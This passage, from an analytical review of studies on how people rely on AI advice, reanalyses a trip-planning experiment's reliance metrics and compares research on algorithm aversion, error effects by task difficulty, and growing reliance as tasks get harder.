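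The results did not support the last prediction. For trips taking place now, accuracy with initial disagreement fell steadily as features were added. For trips in two weeks, it fell between four and eight features, then recovered at twelve, where it was higher than for immediate trips of the same complexity. Overall accuracy also recovered, to around the AI's own level. Salimzadeh and colleagues rejected their third hypothesis because of this recovery, which they describe as a turning point at which people begin to rely on the AI more appropriately.

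They suggest that people facing the hardest trips felt out of their depth, gave up some control and followed the AI. If so, better judgement may have played no part, since following all the advice would also have brought them to the AI's level. The recovery also fits poorly with the wider claim, because on this account people in the most demanding condition did better by relying on the AI more.

### The argument from these results

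Salimzadeh and colleagues draw their conclusion from three premises:

1. People under-rely on AI in simple tasks. With four features, they switched to right advice in only 22% of the cases where their first answer was wrong.
2. They rely on it more in complex tasks, where both switching and RAIR were higher.
3. They do not recognise wrong advice in complex tasks. RSR was 0.64 with four features and 0.38 with twelve.

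They infer that the rise in RAIR was not an improvement, because people were following the AI more without telling good advice from bad, and that this excessive reliance lowered accuracy. In support, they report that participants chose a final answer within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice, without carefully rechecking the information or exploring other routes.

The warning about RAIR is correct because RAIR cannot detect over-reliance. But the premises describe how often people made each kind of error, and RAIR and RSR cover only some of the decisions in which an error was possible. The agreement fraction and overall accuracy cover all of those decisions, and they show a different pattern.

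### Agreement did not rise with complexity

The agreement fraction was 0.62 with four features and about 0.55 with eight or twelve, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At every level of complexity, participants ended up with the AI's answer less often than the AI was right, and the gap was larger in the complex tasks. Schoeffer and colleagues, whose framework compares these two rates, call such a shortfall under-reliance.

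As trips became more complex, people switched to the AI's answer in a larger share of disagreements, but final agreement did not rise, because their first answers matched the AI's less often. If 18% of initial disagreements on simple trips ended in a switch and final agreement was 62%, people must have disagreed with the AI at first on about 46% of those trips. The same rough calculation gives 62% for medium complexity and 68% for high.

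Agreement and accuracy together also limit how often each error can have occurred. Salimzadeh and colleagues do not make this calculation, which assumes that the agreement fraction refers to final answers. If each trip had only two possible routes, then:

Right advice followed = (agreement + accuracy − ⅓) ÷ 2

Wrong advice followed = (agreement − accuracy + ⅓) ÷ 2

Both results are shares of all decisions, and the ⅓ is the share of trips with wrong advice. For simple trips, the first formula gives (0.62 + 0.79 − 0.33) ÷ 2, or about 0.54. The AI was right on 0.67 of trips, so people followed about 81% of its correct advice (0.54 ÷ 0.67) and rejected the other 19%.

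With more than two routes, the formulas give upper limits on both errors instead of exact values, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong route. The lower limit for rejecting correct advice comes from assuming that the advice was correct whenever people agreed with it.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 7–19% | 19–41% | 18–38% |
| Wrong advice followed | at most 24% | at most 44% | at most 41% |

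The published averages are rounded, which could move these limits by a point or so.

The first row is evidence against the premise that people under-rely on AI in simple tasks. Participants rejected right advice less often there than at medium complexity, and this holds for almost any number of routes because the two ranges barely overlap. RAIR suggested the opposite because it excludes everyone who chose the right route before seeing the advice. Few people needed correcting on simple trips. Those who did may have been stubborn, but they received only a small share of the AI's right advice.

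The second row is less conclusive because its meaning depends on how many routes people could choose from. If there were only two, people followed wrong advice nearly twice as often at medium complexity as at low, which supports the premise that wrong advice went unnoticed. But if there were many, we cannot tell from agreement and accuracy alone that over-reliance grew.

The number of routes therefore matters, but the study's description does not give it. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024), a follow-up experiment in which people worked in pairs, used a nearly identical trip-planning task with ten possible routes. If the original also had ten, the upper limits probably overstate both errors. The full list of tasks is public in *Code underlying the publication* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju) and should show how many routes each trip had.

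The results for uncertainty are similar. People rejected between 10% and 26% of correct advice for immediate trips and between 19% and 40% for trips two weeks ahead. They followed at most 32% of wrong advice for immediate trips and at most 41% for trips two weeks ahead.

The two-route figures also provide a check on the claim that excessive reliance lowered accuracy. Participants gave 21 more wrong answers per 100 decisions at medium complexity than at low. Between 14 and 15 of these came from rejecting right advice, and only 6 or 7 from following wrong advice. Under-reliance therefore accounted for about two thirds of the additional wrong answers, even under the assumption that gives over-reliance its highest possible rate.

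Salimzadeh and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits this better than their main argument does. They suggest that participants did poorly at medium complexity because they misjudged their own abilities and the AI's, mainly by overestimating their own. Overconfident people would probably reject too much advice.

In signal detection terms, *d*′ measures how well final choices separated right advice from wrong. On the two-route figures, it was 1.56 at low complexity, 0.38 at medium and 0.53 at high. The criterion *c*, which measures reluctance to end up with the AI's answer, stayed close to zero (−0.09, −0.04 and −0.04). This suggests that people sided with the AI about as readily on more complex trips, but more often when its advice was wrong. These values include trips on which people picked the AI's route before they saw its advice, so they partly reflect how well people could plan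 a trip unaided. The lower *d*′ therefore does not prove that people became worse at evaluating advice.

All of this would change if the agreement fraction referred to first answers. He and colleagues' formula counts decisions that match the system's but does not specify whether these are first or final decisions. Researchers ordinarily use the final decision, but the published averages fit either reading.

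### Participants with no case to count

In this experiment, each person's RAIR and RSR are based on especially few cases. Each participant received wrong advice on only one trip, so RSR is undefined for anyone whose initial route for that trip was wrong.

A researcher can leave such participants out of the average or give them a score, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose 20 people receive wrong advice on an easy trip and 20 on a hard one. On the easy trip, 16 are right at first and 12 of them keep their answer. On the hard trip, eight are right at first and six keep theirs. Leaving out the people who were wrong at first gives an average RSR of 0.75 on both trips. Scoring them zero gives 12/20, or 0.60, on the easy trip and 6/20, or 0.30, on the hard one, even though people who were right at first resisted the wrong advice at the same rate on both.

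The real drop, from 0.64 to 0.34, is about the same size as the invented one. The description of the trip-planning study does not explain how the researchers scored people without a qualifying case, and He and colleagues give no rule for such people alongside their formulas. The published averages contain two signs that the researchers may have given these people a zero.

When a task has two possible answers, the switch fraction is a weighted average of RAIR and 1 − RSR, so it should lie between them. In the experiment, it was below both in every group.

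| | Switch fraction | RAIR | 1 − RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Medium complexity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| High complexity | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Trip now | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Trip in two weeks | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Scoring empty cases as zero could produce this pattern, because it would lower RSR and so inflate 1 − RSR. Having more than two routes could also produce it, because the person and the AI can first choose different bad routes. Those disagreements count towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR, so a low rate of switching in them would lower the switch fraction.

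The other sign is harder to explain with extra routes. Accuracy with initial disagreement combines the cases behind RAIR and RSR, so it too should normally lie between them, but it was higher than both in four of the five groups. At medium complexity, for example, it was 0.40, while RAIR was 0.33 and RSR was 0.34. When both the person and the AI started with a bad route, the final answer would usually be wrong, which would lower this figure. Scoring empty cases as zero would lower RAIR and RSR but affect accuracy with initial disagreement much less, since most participants must have disagreed with the AI at least once.

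Neither sign is proof, because each published figure is an average of participants' individual ratios, and the participants with a RAIR value are not all the same people as those with an RSR value. Such averages can fall outside the expected range even when the researchers leave out every empty case.

The same oddity appears in another experiment that He and Gadiraju worked on. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the AI's advice was wrong on two reviews in each batch of ten. Before an exercise that exposed the AI's weaknesses, the switch fraction was 0.34, RAIR was 0.38 and 1 − RSR was 0.36. Afterwards they were 0.28, 0.30 and 0.39. The switch fraction was below both other figures each time. Extra answer options cannot be the cause, because a review can only be fake or genuine. The remaining explanations are the scoring of empty cases or the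 averaging.

### What zeros would mean for the argument

The follow-up makes it possible to estimate how much difference zeros would make. The trip-planning study doesn't report how accurate first answers were, but Salimzadeh and Gadiraju do. Their participants were right 76% of the time with four features and 55% with eight, before they discussed the trip or saw any advice. The estimate assumes that these rates also held in the original experiment, whatever the AI was about to recommend, and that a mistake on one trip did not make a mistake on another more likely.

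On simple trips, 76% of participants would then have had a case that counted towards RSR. Only 42% would have had one that counted towards RAIR, which required a wrong first answer on at least one of the two trips with right advice. At medium complexity, the shares would be 55% for RSR and 70% for RAIR. Dividing the published averages by these shares removes the effect of the zeros.

| | Low (4 features) | Medium (8 features) |
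|---|---|---|
| RAIR as published | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| RAIR without the zeros | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RSR as published | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| RSR without the zeros | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The rise in RAIR disappears, because people with a wrong first answer would have accepted right advice about half the time at both levels. They would not have under-relied on advice more for simple trips. RSR still falls, but by 22 points instead of 30 and from a higher starting point, and most people who were right at first would have kept their answer even with eight features. On this reading, the first two premises have much less support, and the third holds in a weaker form, in which people gave up right answers more often in the harder task but did not simply stop noticing wrong advice.

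These assumptions also predict final accuracy, so they can help test which way of scoring the researchers used. If they scored empty cases as zero, accuracy should have been about 80% with four features and 62% with eight. If they left empty cases out, it should have been about 70% and 53%. The actual figures were 79% and 58%. The result for simple trips clearly favours scoring as zero, while the result for medium complexity falls between the two predictions. The figures without the zeros also imply somewhat more switching than the study found, so at least one of the assumptions must be inaccurate.

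If empty cases did score zero, both errors can be estimated more precisely, without using the follow-up or assuming a number of routes. The published RSR would then be the share of participants who started with the right route on the trip with wrong advice and kept it. Subtracting their correct answers from overall accuracy leaves the correct answers that came from following right advice. This ignores anyone who found the right route only after seeing wrong advice. People would have rejected about 14% of right advice at low complexity, 30% at medium and 28% at high. They would have followed about 13%, 22% and 20% of wrong advice at the same three levels.

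Both errors would therefore have become more common in complex tasks, and people would have rejected correct advice about twice as often as in simple ones. Both errors also increase in the two-route calculation, which does not depend on how the researchers scored empty cases. The most probable reading of the experiment is that over-reliance and under-reliance both increased, rather than that people shifted from under-reliance to over-reliance.

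Readers cannot tell from the published averages how the researchers treated empty cases. They should be able to find out by recalculating the ratios from *Data underlying the publication* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), a public record of the participants' behaviour.

### Other limits of the experiment

The experiment had many participants but only 24 trip scenarios, four for each condition and eight for each level of complexity. If two routes in one of the medium scenarios happened to be almost equally good, people would have made more mistakes on it for reasons unrelated to the number of features. The statistical tests allow for chance differences between groups of people but not between sets of scenarios. Differences between the scenarios might explain why accuracy fell sharply between four and eight features and then stopped falling, although a real limit on how much people can hold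 in mind could produce the same pattern.

The experiment did not fully separate complexity from uncertainty. Half of the features in the simple scenarios could change over time, as traffic and weather do, and the researchers raised that proportion in the medium- and high-complexity scenarios to increase uncertainty. For trips two weeks ahead, scenarios with more features were therefore also less certain. The comparison is cleaner for immediate trips, because every value was exact. For those trips, accuracy with initial disagreement fell from simple to medium complexity and again from medium to high.

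Without knowing how accurate first answers were, we also cannot tell how much of the fall in final accuracy came from reliance. In the follow-up, first answers were 21 points less accurate with eight features than with four, which matches the drop in final accuracy between those levels in the original experiment. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two experiments involved different people, but it suggests that the trips became harder to plan and that worse use of advice may have added little to the loss.

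The participants had little at stake and no professional knowledge of route planning. This is normal for this kind of research. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A dispatcher who plans routes every day might find twelve features routine.

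## Do people under-rely on AI in simple tasks?

The first premise of the 2024 argument is that people reject too much correct advice when a task is simple. The trip-planning figures support this only weakly, and whether people reject too much also depends on what counts as a mistake. People who are usually right on their own are still sometimes wrong, and often can't tell when. Rejecting correct advice on one of those occasions counts as under-reliance, but they may have followed a sensible rule and been unlucky.

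### When keeping a wrong answer is good policy

Suppose a person answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 900 right. An AI system gets 67% right. Assume their mistakes are independent, so the AI does equally well on the questions the person gets right and the ones the person gets wrong.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 603 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 297 |
| AI right, person wrong | 67 |
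| Both wrong | 33 |

The person and the AI disagree on 364 questions, and the person is right on 297 of them, or 82%. If the person has no way to identify the other 67, they do best by keeping every answer. Keeping every answer yields 900 correct answers, compared with 670 for switching every time, but it also yields a RAIR of 0, the worst possible score.

Whether or not their mistakes are independent, a person who is right more often than the AI overall does better by always keeping their own answer than by always switching to the AI's, because switching changes nothing when the two agree. The independence assumption affects only how often the person is right when they disagree. Even if the AI were right on all 100 of the person's mistakes, the person would still be right in 77% of disagreements.

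Most people have some idea which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and that can change the best policy. Suppose a person feels sure on 800 questions and gets 780 right, but feels unsure on the other 200 and gets only 120 right. On the unsure questions, the AI's 67% accuracy beats the person's 60%. Switching to the AI's answer on those questions alone raises the total from 900 to 914 and RAIR from 0 to 0.80. A person who ignored their doubts would be making a real but small error of judgement, losing 14 correct answers in 1,000 questions.

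People in the follow-up were right 76% of the time when they planned simple trips unaided. If people in the trip-planning experiment were as accurate, keeping their own route was a better default than adopting the AI's. Calling their low RAIR a mistake would require evidence that they had good reason to act on doubts about their own routes.

A recent experiment shows an extreme gap between how a study scores reliance and what policy would serve participants best. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults six questions comparing populations, and each time the AI recommended the option the participant had not chosen. The advice was therefore right exactly when the participant was wrong. Anyone who could get more than half the questions right should have ignored all of it, yet the study counts a switch away from a wrong answer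 as appropriate reliance. For about half the participants, the AI acknowledged their point of view and built its message around it. This raised the odds of switching by 80% when the advice was right and by 51% when it was wrong, but the difference between those effects was not statistically significant. Mizrak and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether people respond to an AI's accuracy.

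### Algorithm aversion

Some experiments avoid the problem of luck by asking people to choose a policy directly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast past students' performance as a class percentile. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Others made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

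The model was the better choice in every condition of every study. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them, who made up 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts across the five studies.

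People seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts barely changed, although their errors were larger than the model's. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar asymmetry among people using a fault-diagnosis aid. The aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did.

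Seeing a model perform did not always make people much less likely to choose it. In one study, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among those who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

This is real under-reliance, because participants had a better policy available, many had seen evidence that it was better, and they turned it down. But it does not show that people generally avoid algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which itself argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, points out that other researchers cite the 2015 result as though it were about how often people use algorithms. The result concerns what people do after seeing an algorithm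 err.

These tasks weren't simple either. Even the model missed a student's true percentile by about 22 points on average. However, one of the five studies is relevant to how easy a task is. All 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues varied how they were paid. Some earned money for forecasts within five percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within 20, and some according to their average error.

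People with the generous 20-point target were the least likely to choose the model. The difference was clear compared with the average-error group (*p* = 0.003) and borderline compared with the five-point group (*p* = 0.059). They were about as confident in the model as other people were (2.84 against 2.73) but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). In a statistical analysis, their higher self-confidence accounted for the drop in choosing the model.

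That is probably the best support for the premise in this group of studies. When success looks easy, people may reject good advice because they feel sure of themselves, without thinking less of the adviser. But only the definition of success had changed, and the forecasts were no simpler.

### When an aid fails at something easy

People might also under-rely on AI in simple tasks because errors look worse when the task is easy. A radiographer who sees software miss an obvious fracture may reasonably wonder what else it misses.

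Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this idea in 2006 in two experiments where people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms.

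In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites the work as evidence that people underestimate a detector's reliability after it fails on images that look easy. It adds that people may forgive a miss more readily when the light is poor or the object is far away.

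The extra disagreement appeared on the difficult trials, so the finding explains how an easy task can cause under-reliance on a hard one. That is almost the reverse of what would support the 2024 claim. The finding is still relevant to that claim, because someone who has seen an AI make mistakes on simple trips may later reject its advice on complex ones.

People who expect an AI aid to fail at hard tasks because it failed at an easy one are judging it as they would a colleague. A human inspector who overlooks a large crack will probably overlook small ones too. But software can fail for reasons that have little to do with what people find hard, and when it does, an error on an easy task is much weaker evidence of how it performs on other tasks.

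In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect with generative AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The researchers set a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so people did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

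Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 after errors on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues do not compare the bids with what the tool was worth, but the comparison is informative. With a 50-cent prize, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants bid well below 45 cents for the more accurate tool and slightly below 25 cents for the less accurate one. Some caution was reasonable, since they had to write the prompts themselves and could lose money. But they undervalued the more accurate tool most, because their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. Participants seem to have been generally wary and to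 have responded weakly to errors, with little sign that they abandoned the tool once it had failed.

Participants who saw easy errors came away expecting less from AI than those who saw hard errors (*p* = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues in 2022 and by Raux and Dreyfuss in 2025, in which people also gave lower estimates of accuracy after errors on tasks labelled easy. In the diagram experiment, this lower opinion showed up in behaviour only among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, they bid less if the errors had been easy. The researchers had not planned that comparison.

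Participants in this experiment could not earn the reward by drawing a diagram themselves, so they never had to choose between the AI and their own ability. If self-confidence makes people reject advice on easy tasks, the experiment could not have detected this.

### Trusting the AI because the task is easy

People might instead over-rely on AI in simple tasks because they assume it cannot fail there. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest that people who see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions expect it to manage simple arithmetic. They offer this as part of the reason people use such models when they should not, but their work starts from this assumption and does not test it.

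*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated how well AI agents performed relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this.

That expectation could lead to either under-reliance or over-reliance. People who have seen an AI fail at an easy task will doubt it on a hard one, as the target-detection participants did, while people who have only seen it succeed at a hard task will trust it on an easy one. The two accounts may therefore describe the same reasoning applied to different experiences.

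People also seem too optimistic about how useful AI is for easy work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save them 68.5 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones, and participants overestimated the saving on both. This suggests that people may use AI on easy tasks even when they gain little from it, but it does not show that they accept its wrong answers on those tasks.

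*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether there is any range of questions easy enough that models make no errors, or that people catch the errors they do make.

The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a timetable. To measure difficulty, they asked people how likely a person would be to fail at each kind of item and put the results on a scale from 0 to 100. They worded every question in 15 different ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

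The models did worse on harder questions, as people would expect, but they also failed on some of the easiest. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right in any of the five areas. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Later models were less likely than earlier ones to decline to answer, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

In a separate survey, participants recruited through Prolific marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues counted how often people marked a wrong answer as correct. This was rare only for easy additions and for a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. In the other three areas, people marked wrong answers as correct at every level of difficulty.

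This counts against a strict reading of the premise, because people who accept wrong answers to easy questions are over-relying where, according to the 2024 argument, they should under-rely. It does not show that they over-rely more on easy questions than on hard ones. Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the model's, so the survey data can't be used to distinguish people who abandoned a right answer from people who never had one.

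The "easy" questions were also easy only relative to the others, and might still have been hard for an ordinary person to check. Most participants were not experts, and many questions were too hard for the general public. The three sample geography questions in the article all have expected failure rates above 90%.

### What newer models change

The error rates in the *Nature* study are now out of date. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from models released later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These individual examples show that models still made errors on easy tasks, but not how often.

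Stringham and colleagues give a better idea of the trend. They examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required, and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. (Both counts leave out one skill as an outlier.)

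The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the older error rates should not be applied to them. They may still make mistakes on easy tasks. In April 2026, Anthis and colleagues still described AI systems as failing at some things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word, although the studies they cited for this were from 2023 and 2024.

Better models also change which behaviour counts as a mistake. Suppose the person who gets 900 of 1,000 easy questions right now has an AI that gets 990 right, again with independent errors. They disagree on 108 questions, and the AI is right on 99 of those. Keeping every answer was the best simple policy with the 67%-accurate system, but here it yields 90 fewer correct answers than always following the AI. A person who formed the habit with an older model and kept it would now be under-relying.

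### Telling the two accounts apart

Whether people under-rely or over-rely on AI for easy questions should depend on how often the AI gets them wrong and whether people have seen it make those mistakes.

| | Person has seen easy errors | Person has not seen easy errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI often wrong on easy questions | Rejecting advice is often justified | Over-reliance is likely |
| AI rarely wrong on easy questions | Under-reliance is likely | Following advice is usually right, but rare errors get through |

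None of these experiments compares easy and hard cases both among people who have seen the AI make an error and among people who have not. Everyone in the diagram study saw at least one error. The business school study included people with no experience of the model, but did not compare easy and hard cases. Zhou and colleagues measured how people judged outputs, but did not vary what those people had seen the models do before.

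A suitable experiment would keep the AI's accuracy on hard questions constant and vary its accuracy on easy ones. Half of the participants would see its record on easy questions. All participants would then answer each question, rate their confidence, see the AI's advice, and give a final answer. If only people who had seen easy errors rejected right advice, algorithm aversion would be the likely cause. If people assumed that AI cannot fail at simple things, those who had seen no errors would give up right answers for wrong ones. If both groups kept their own answers equally often, the explanation would probably be self-confidence, which is justified whenever people are more accurate than the AI.

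## Why people rely on AI more as tasks get harder

The second premise of the 2024 argument is that people rely on AI more when a task is complex. In the trip-planning experiment, people with more features to weigh switched to the AI's answer in a larger share of disagreements. Other experiments have found a similar rise, but it is often small. Some of it has little to do with AI, since people also take more advice from other people when a task gets harder.

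### Advice from an algorithm and advice from a crowd

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared advice from algorithms with advice from other people in three experiments with about 1,500 participants. Each participant saw ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. They guessed how many people were in each photograph, saw advice, and guessed again. Each easy photograph was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so the easy and hard photographs showed the same sort of scene.

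The advice was labeled as either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. Only the label differed, so the quality of the advice cannot explain any difference in how people treated the two sources.

Since the answers were numbers, a person could move part of the way towards the advice. Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved:

Weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

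Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240 gives the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

In all three experiments, the algorithm's lead over the crowd was larger on hard photographs than on easy ones.

| Experiment | Advice | Growth in the algorithm's lead on hard photographs (95% interval) |
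|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always correct | 0.036 (0.004 to 0.068) |
| 2 | Always correct | 0.038 (0.002 to 0.074) |
| 3 | Correct half the time, otherwise double the true number | 0.037 (0.004 to 0.071) |

The three estimates are very similar, but each is only just distinguishable from zero. They are also small compared with the effect of difficulty. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice about 0.17 more. Most of the extra reliance on the algorithm would therefore have occurred with human advice too.

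In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, so giving it more weight could only help. The third experiment is more informative about judgement because some of its advice was inflated. People gave accurate advice about 0.11 more weight than inflated advice on easy photographs, but the reported coefficients imply that this difference disappeared on hard ones. Even inflated advice could help some people, though. For example, someone who guesses 400 when the true number is 1,000, and sees advice of 2,000, gets closer to the truth by moving a third of the way towards the advice.

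Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had different results. Logg and colleagues found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, and Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that they varied difficulty more strongly and precisely than those studies did. But they acknowledge that counting heads is tedious, which may make people unusually willing to leave it to a machine. People might behave differently when a hard task calls for negotiation or taste.

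### Searching with an AI's help

Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, used a task closer to an analyst's work. Participants saw a map with 2,000 social media posts from an invented city during an epidemic, and had up to ten minutes to tag the posts that mentioned illness. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard one. Once a participant had tagged three posts, an AI system suggested ten more and updated its suggestions after every tag.

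In a study by Ha and colleagues, participants acted on the AI's suggestions 50% of the time in the easy version of the task and 57% in the hard one (*p* = 0.039), even though the AI was less accurate there. The researchers call the effect small. Marking a suggestion as irrelevant also counted as acting on it, so some of the increase may come from people rejecting bad suggestions. People in the hard version did not report more trust in the AI, and may have trusted it slightly less.

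Of the suggestions people accepted, 1.45% were irrelevant in the easy version and 2.97% in the hard one. Ha and colleagues interpret the increase as greater over-reliance. But the AI also made more irrelevant suggestions in the hard version, so people would have accepted more of them even if they accepted the same fraction in both versions.

Using the AI more in the hard version also made sense, because someone browsing at random would have to open about eleven posts to find a relevant one, compared with about three in the easy version. A suggestion could therefore be less accurate in the hard version and still save more work. Across both versions, people with the AI's help found more relevant posts than control groups without it.

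### What the house-hunting study found

The original results of the Tolmeijer experiment are less clear-cut than the null result Salimzadeh and colleagues cite it for. The experiment may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people rely on AI more as tasks get harder.

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, asked 201 people to search 12 listings for the one house that met every constraint. The simpler searches had three constraints and the more complex ones had five. Participants did one search of each kind in each of three sessions over a week, and could ask an AI system for a suggestion.

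Complexity significantly affected accuracy in four of the six searches. The exceptions were the second searches of the first and third sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that by then people had become used to the task. Learning may well have offset complexity in those two searches, but it does not explain why the difference was significant in both searches of the second session and the first search of the third.

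The null result is also about accuracy. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not test whether people relied on the AI more with five constraints than with three, so their study is not evidence for or against the second premise.

Among people who opened the AI's suggestion, 62% submitted it when it was right and only 15% did so when it was wrong. This may be because they could check the suggested house by clicking on it and comparing its details with a short list of constraints, which took much less work than searching all the listings.

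### Losing confidence in one's own answer

One explanation is that people become less sure of their own answers as tasks get harder. They then compare their confidence in their first answer with their confidence in the AI. If the task has not made them doubt the AI as much, the AI seems more reliable than they are, so they are more likely to ask for its advice and follow it. This does not require more trust in the AI than before, which may be why trust scores can stay the same while reliance rises.

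In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) compared people's confidence in themselves with their confidence in generative AI. They asked 200 US adults to write plans for four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants rated both kinds of confidence before each plan. They could then request a plan that the researchers had generated with GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked.

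Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events. The odds of a request were roughly five times as high with each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and about 80% lower with the same increase in self-confidence.

Self-confidence was much less strongly linked to how people used the advice once they had it. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by the similarity between the participant's text and the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional standard deviation of self-confidence was associated with a similarity score only 0.03 lower. Many people who asked for the AI's plan kept most of it, and 53% of their plans scored above 0.8. Self-confidence may therefore matter more to whether people consult an AI than to how closely they follow its advice.

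These results are correlations, so low self-confidence may not have caused the requests. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues tested whether advice affects confidence by randomly assigning 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves on the event they had just planned. It had no measurable effect on their confidence before a later event that they planned without help. The study therefore found no evidence that using AI on one task makes people doubt themselves on the next.

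Neither study varied difficulty, but Bogert and colleagues did, and their participants were less confident in their first guesses on hard photographs, by about 0.6 points on a four-point scale. Participants also gave more weight to advice on hard photographs, but this extra weight fell from 0.13 to 0.08 when the analysis adjusted for confidence and several other factors. Lower confidence could account for some of that reduction, although the other adjustments may also have contributed.

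If this explanation is correct, how hard a task feels should affect reliance more than how complex it is. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Parkes that found this with a computerised decision aid. It also cites one by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI when they thought their own performance was poor.

This explanation is also consistent with people relying on AI too little in hard tasks. If someone's accuracy drops sharply but their confidence drops only slightly, they will follow more advice than before, but still less than they should. Salimzadeh and colleagues suspected this kind of overconfidence among people planning trips of medium complexity.

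### Weighing the effort

A second explanation is effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people either engage with the task, by solving it themselves or checking the AI's answer, or simply accept the answer. People choose by weighing the effort of each strategy against what they expect to gain from it, though not necessarily consciously.

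As a task gets harder, solving it takes more work, but accepting the AI's answer takes no more work than before. Accepting therefore becomes more attractive, unless the reward for being right also rises. People who accept answers without checking them also accept the wrong ones.

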